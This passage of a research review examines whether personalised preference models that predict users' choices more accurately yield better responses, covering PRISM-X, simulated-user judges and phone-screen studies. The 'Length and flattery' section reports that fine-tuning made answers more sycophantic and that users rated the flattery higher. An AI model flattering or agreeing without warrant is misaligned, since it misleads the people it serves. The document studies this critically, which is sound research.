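The six-model comparison hardly conflicts with Rezk and colleagues' findings. Both correlations are imprecise, and both are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. The real contrast is with FaST and P-Check, where better preference models did lead to better text. The designs differ in several ways:

| Study | Did only the preference model change? | Whose preferences? | Measure of quality |
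|---|---|---|---|
| Rezk and colleagues, titles | Yes, apart from the reward's weight | Real authors, inferred from their titles | Overlap with the author's title |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Yes | Rubrics based on users' questions | Language model with the rubric |
| Kim and colleagues | No, the decoder changed too | Simulated personas | Reward model and GPT judge |
| Thonet and colleagues | Yes, within each method | Simulated users | GPT-4o-mini with the user's profile |
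| Seo and Lee | Mostly, but two baselines selected differently | BESPOKE's users | BESPOKE's metric and overlap with a reference |
| *Rethinking Personalized Generation* | The selector changed, but its pairwise accuracy was not the variable | Real and benchmark users | Overlap with the user's text |

The most obvious difference is that the preference model scores finished responses in FaST and P-Check, as it does in an accuracy test, while most of Rezk and colleagues' reward models had to score fragments. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* comes closest to testing the effect of this difference directly, because it uses the same ranker to select finished responses and to steer decoding. Steering achieved only part of the gain from selection. A preference model that is useful for selecting responses can therefore be much less useful for steering decoding, though this ranker steers differently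 from ARGS.

Another possible cause is how much the preference model could change the text, since differences between preference models are easier to see when the models have more influence. Rezk and colleagues' guided titles probably stayed close to the unguided ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, guidance raised the policy's average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, so it changed the policy's choices substantially. Online-DPO and RFT go further and change the policy itself.

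The test pairs also differ in how closely they resemble the choices made during generation. FaST's questionnaires offer several reasonable answers that vary in tone, detail or boldness, as the policy's own candidates do. The pairs in Pref-LaMP mainly test whether a title fits the abstract, and the policy's own titles probably all fit.

Finally, how well accuracy seems to predict quality depends on how quality is measured. A judge who knows that an ELIP user likes jokes will reward any good joke, and the same short profile determined the user's choices in the accuracy test. Accuracy should predict quality better when both are based on one simple description, which is easy to arrange with simulated users. Word overlap, used to score titles, gives no credit to a title that the author would have liked but that uses other words. FaST's results may therefore overstate how well accuracy would predict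 quality for real people, while the results on titles may understate it.

No experiment has changed these features one at a time. Using Rezk and colleagues' reward models to pick among complete titles would show whether decoding was the obstacle. If the more accurate models still didn't pick better titles than the less accurate ones, the test pairs or the word-overlap measure would be the more likely obstacle.

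## Having new responses judged by the user, a substitute or a reference text

Datasets such as PRISM hold people's judgements of old responses, but those people are usually no longer available to judge new responses when a developer generates them. Kim and colleagues therefore tested new text mainly on simulated personas.

### What each substitute can miss

Researchers who can't ask the user generally use one of four substitutes:

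| Substitute | What the researcher needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reward model trained on the user's choices | Thousands of choices by one person | Tastes that the old pairs didn't test, and errors it shares with the reward model that guided the text |
| A language model judge with a profile or rubric | A description of the user | Tastes that the user didn't mention or can't put into words |
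| A simulated user who also holds the conversation | A description of the user | The same tastes, and how the real person would write and react |
| Similarity to the user's own text | Something the user wrote for the same task | Good responses in other words, and differences between what people write and what they like to read |

The larger reward model learns from choices instead of a description. Kim and colleagues could train one for each simulated persona, but PRISM participants made far too few choices for this. The larger model is also not independent of the models it tests. If the chosen responses in the data happen to contain more headings, both the guiding reward model and the larger one may learn to reward headings. Text with too many headings will then score well on both.

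A model judge needs much less data, but it has only the information in the user's profile. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 12 people described the kinds of screen they like, then chose between pairs of phone screens. Some who had asked for minimal designs picked the denser layout when the extra information made browsing easier. A model judge working from their descriptions could easily have picked the other layout.

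Comparing responses with the user's own text avoids this problem, because the real user wrote the reference for the same task. This method suits titles and emails but is of little use for ordinary conversation, because people don't write out the answer they hope to get from an assistant.

### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, shows that researchers can sometimes go back to the original participants. In September 2025, about 22 months after the first study, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned and judged four models:

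- **Base model:** Llama 3.1 8B without further training.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM choices.
- **Personalised fine-tuning:** the same model after training on the same choices with P-DPO, Li and colleagues' method, which also learns an embedding for each participant.
- **Profile prompting:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt. For some participants, the description contained only demographic details. For others, it added their stated preferences and GPT-4o's summary of their past conversations and choices.

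Each participant completed four trials: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each trial, they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four answers side by side and chose their favourite. The models had neutral labels and random positions. Participants then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

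| Model | First choice | Rating compared with base | Rating compared with base, adjusted for length | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM, with or without personalisation. Personalisation added 1.46 points to the ratings (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). Participants ranked the personalised model above the pooled one 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%).

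Technical failures make the rating gap less certain. A model failed to produce a response at some point in 6.7% of conversations, and a failure on the first turn cost it about 56 points. The pooled model failed more often than the others. The 1.46-point figure includes a statistical adjustment for these failures, and other ways of handling them give different results:

| Treatment of failures | Personalised model's lead over pooled model |
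|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 points |
| Statistical adjustment | 1.5 points |
| Remove the affected conversations | 0.9 points |
| Remove every trial with a failure | 0.7 points |
| Remove every participant who saw a failure | 0.4 points |

The personalised model's lead in first choices is steadier. The odds of choosing it were about 12% higher than for the pooled model, whether the researchers adjusted for failures or removed the affected trials or participants. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests).

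A small gap is consistent with Eldagla and colleagues' failure to recover individual preferences from PRISM, but it doesn't prove that the participants had nearly the same tastes. The researchers suggest that the pooled model may already personalise somewhat through the topics people ask about.

The gap could also come from something other than knowledge of the individual. The personalised model has ten extra learned tokens in front of each prompt, and half of its training loss uses a generic user instead of the real one. The researchers didn't report a control with another participant's embedding.

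Profile prompting came last despite using 17 to 58 times as many tokens as the personalised model's embedding. The researchers caution that they used fairly small open models and did not optimise the prompts, but the 70-billion-parameter version received ratings about 6 points lower than the 8-billion one. Rezk and colleagues had better results from prompting, but they supplied examples of the user's own writing instead of a description.

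### Length and flattery

The researchers asked every model for answers of around 50 words, but the fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for profile prompting. Among answers with similar style scores, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being a participant's first choice.

Adjusting for length almost eliminated the pooled model's advantage over the base model in first choices, reducing its odds ratio from 1.31 to 1.02. The personalised model's odds ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.14. Length therefore explains much of the benefit of fine-tuning, but not the gap in first choices between the two fine-tuned models, whose first answers had about the same average length.

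In the ratings, the same adjustment halves that gap, from 1.46 points to 0.72. This may overcorrect, because the rating analysis uses the length of the whole conversation. People may talk longer to a model they already like, so some of the extra length could result from their preference.

Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers estimated how a one-point difference in each trait related to ratings when length and the other traits stayed the same:

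| Trait | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: concrete answers tailored to the user's situation | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy: flattery and unwarranted agreement | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking: acting as a friend rather than a tool | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

If these relationships were causal, the extra sycophancy would have added about 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as personalisation did. The study can't establish causation, but it shows a limit of bringing users back to judge new responses. Their ratings reflect what they like now, which may include flattery that doesn't help them later. Preference-modelling accuracy has the same limit, because a model scores higher for correctly predicting that someone will choose the flattering answer.

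### Whether the old choices still applied

In 2025, 92% of the participants agreed or strongly agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences. They said this even though the share of them using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% over those two years. Nearly half (46.8%) edited their description, mostly lightly. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

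This is weak evidence that people would repeat their choices between responses. People can easily agree with their own earlier statements, and a general wish such as "be factual" often doesn't settle which of two answers is better. Fine-tuning on the 2023 choices succeeded, which is stronger evidence that some of the preferences behind them lasted, but most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared.

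*PRISM-X* could have linked preference-modelling accuracy to the quality of new text for the same people, but it reports no held-out accuracy for either fine-tuned model. Its appendices give only the training settings. The researchers have released the new judgements, so others can still test part of the link.

Someone could fit several personalised reward models to each participant's 2023 judgements and measure their accuracy on a held-back part. Each reward model would then score the four opening answers from every 2025 trial. The proportion of trials in which its top-scoring answer was the participant's first choice would measure its performance in Best-of-4 sampling, with the real user as judge. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and always picking the personalised model's answer 31.8%. If reward models with higher accuracy on the 2023 judgements also picked more of the 2025 first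 choices, that would be direct evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness for selection.

### How closely simulated users matched the participants

GPT-4o played each participant using the person's demographic details, their description of ideal AI behaviour and a statement of their values. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it conversed with the models itself before ranking them.

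To set a benchmark for individual rankings, the researchers compared each participant's ranking of the models with the order implied by that participant's ratings in the same trial. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If ties are ignored, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

| Source of the ranking | τ | Pairs in the same order as the participant's ranking | Participant's favourite identified |
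|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The same ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | about 59% | about 31% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The row for "the same ranking for everyone" comes from the win rates in *PRISM-X*. It gives the score of a judge that always ranks the models in the participants' overall order (personalised, pooled, base, prompting). GPT-4o did only slightly better than this when it read the real conversations, and slightly worse on pairs when it held its own conversations. This shows that GPT-4o's rankings contained little information about individual participants beyond what most of them liked. Researchers couldn't use the fixed ranking in place of a judge, because they wouldn't know the overall order before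 the study.

The simulated users matched the human rankings much better for the group as a whole. The models' overall strengths, estimated from the simulated rankings, correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. Despite the 0.99 correlation, GPT-4o ranked pooled fine-tuning above personalised fine-tuning when it read the real conversations. The human users ranked them the other way round, and this is the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

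The 79% benchmark isn't a strict upper limit. Participants gave their ratings and rankings only minutes apart, so they were probably more consistent than they would be in a later retest. But if the errors in their ratings and rankings were independent, a perfect predictor could agree with their rankings on 88% of pairs, according to the ceiling formula.

Position bias probably caused some of GPT-4o's errors. Human participants ranked each of the four screen positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its prompt best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias largely cancels out across the group, but it still distorts individual rankings. A tester can reduce it by having the judge rank the same responses in several orders and averaging the results.

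The simulated users' conversations also differed from the humans'. Simulated users often chose broad policy subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while abortion, immigration to Britain and recent events came up almost only in the human conversations. GPT-5.4 rated the humans' messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and 1.2 for sycophancy, and the simulated users' messages 2.3 for naturalness and 3.4 for sycophancy.

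These differences made the tested models' answers to simulated users more sycophantic, specific and opinionated. A developer who evaluates a policy this way is therefore judging responses that real users would not have received. Giving GPT-4o the participant's actual opening prompt didn't make its rankings more accurate, so the choice of subject can't be the only cause of its errors.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers used a simple role-play prompt. Newer simulators may be more faithful, but a developer has to show this for individual users, not just show that the simulator ranks the systems correctly overall.

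### Predicting choices between screens, then generating new ones

Peng and colleagues measured preference-modelling accuracy and then had people judge new designs. They first asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens, generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two participants agreed on 62.4% of the pairs, so a personalised model had plenty of disagreement to learn.

Their method treats a new user as a mixture of these 20 people, who start with equal weights. After each choice by the new user, it multiplies each earlier participant's weight by the probability that they would have made the same choice, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose there are only two earlier participants, and the new user first picks a dark screen that one had an 80% chance of picking and the other a 40% chance. Their weights become two-thirds and one-third. After each update,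 the method shows the new user the pair whose answer is expected to reveal most about the weights. To predict a choice between two unfamiliar screens, it finds similar pairs in the dataset and combines the earlier participants' choices according to the weights.

Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user. The model correctly predicted 62.05% of the held-out judgements when given eight of the new user's choices and 61.12% when given none, a difference of about 22 judgements out of 2,400. About 92% of the model's margin over guessing therefore came from what it had learned about other people.

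Next, 12 new users each described their tastes in writing and made eight choices. They then compared screens for 20 new prompts without knowing which system had produced them:

| System | Average win rate against the other three |
|---|---|
| Written profile in the prompt, preference model picks from 16 screens | 60.35% |
| Written profile in the prompt, model judge with the profile picks from the same 16 | 50.9% |
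| Written profile in the prompt, no judge | 47.5% |
| No information about the user | 41.25% |

The first two systems differed only in how they selected from the same candidates. They picked the same screen in 23 of 240 cases, so the choice of selector mattered. The preference model came first in 96.8% of the analyses that resampled the participants, and it beat the model judge on 12 of the 20 prompts.

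This is good evidence that a preference model trained on people's choices can select better designs than a judge with a written profile. It is much weaker evidence that learning about the individual helped, because the comparison did not include a version of the model with equal weights, which had been only 0.93 points less accurate. That version might have won just as often by selecting screens that most people like.

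The study also can't show how closely quality follows accuracy, because it tested only one preference model on new designs and the accuracy figures come from other people. Peng and colleagues warn that accuracy on existing pairs doesn't necessarily measure how well a model selects, and they call for research on the connection.

The win rate that Shenfeld and colleagues measured with real users was against GPT-4o's default responses, so it doesn't by itself distinguish an improvement that most people would like from one that suits the individual.

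### Designing a small study with returning users

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by running two sessions, one or two weeks apart. *PRISM-X* brought back 35% of the original participants after two years, and fewer should drop out over a shorter gap. Participants need to agree at the start to be invited back.

In the first session, all participants judge the same 40 pairs, 25 for adaptation and 15 for testing. Each participant also writes their own prompts for the second session.

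Between the sessions, the researcher fits these versions of one reward model, all starting from the same public model:

- a pooled version trained on everyone's adaptation pairs;
- a personalised version trained on the same pairs, with a personal part for each participant;
- the personalised version with another participant's personal part, as a control;
- the personalised version with a personal part fitted to only five of the participant's pairs.

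The policy generates 16 candidates for each prompt, and each version picks the one it ranks highest from that same set. The main comparison is between the personalised and pooled versions. The five-pair version will probably be less accurate on the test pairs than the full version. Comparing their picks shows whether lower accuracy leads to worse responses when the model, candidates and selection method stay the same.

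The researcher should generate every response before the second session and check it for errors, so that technical failures don't count against one system. Blinding requires neutral labels, random positions and identical formatting. The researcher should also exclude responses that mention the participant's profile, because they reveal which system knew about the user. Asking people which response feels more personalised doesn't replace the comparison with another participant's version, because the answer participants found most personalised in *PRISM-X* was also their favourite in 79.4% of trials.

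For half the prompts, the candidate responses should all be within about 10% of the same length, and for the other half, length can vary. If the personalised version wins only when length varies, the researcher should check whether it gives longer answers to some people and shorter ones to others. That pattern could reflect individual taste, whereas longer answers for everyone would not.

The second session should also repeat about ten pairs from the first, with the order reversed and the earlier choices hidden. Peng and colleagues showed 13 participants their earlier choices on pairs that had divided the group, and 92.7% of the choices stayed the same. This may reflect people's willingness to stand by an answer they can see more than the stability of their preferences.

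The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. If each person compares the personalised and pooled versions on 20 prompts, and people's true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level requires roughly:

| True win rate of personalised over pooled | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20 |
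| 55% | 70 |
| 53% | 200 |
| 51% | 1,760 |

These figures count only prompts for which the two versions pick different responses. If the versions agree half the time, each participant needs 40 prompts to provide 20 comparisons. The researcher should report how often the versions agree, because frequent agreement means the personal part has little effect on what users receive.

At the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid, two 50-minute sessions for 70 people would cost £1,400 before recruitment fees. A study of this size is large enough to detect a 55% win rate, but probably not one as low as the 51% in *PRISM-X*.
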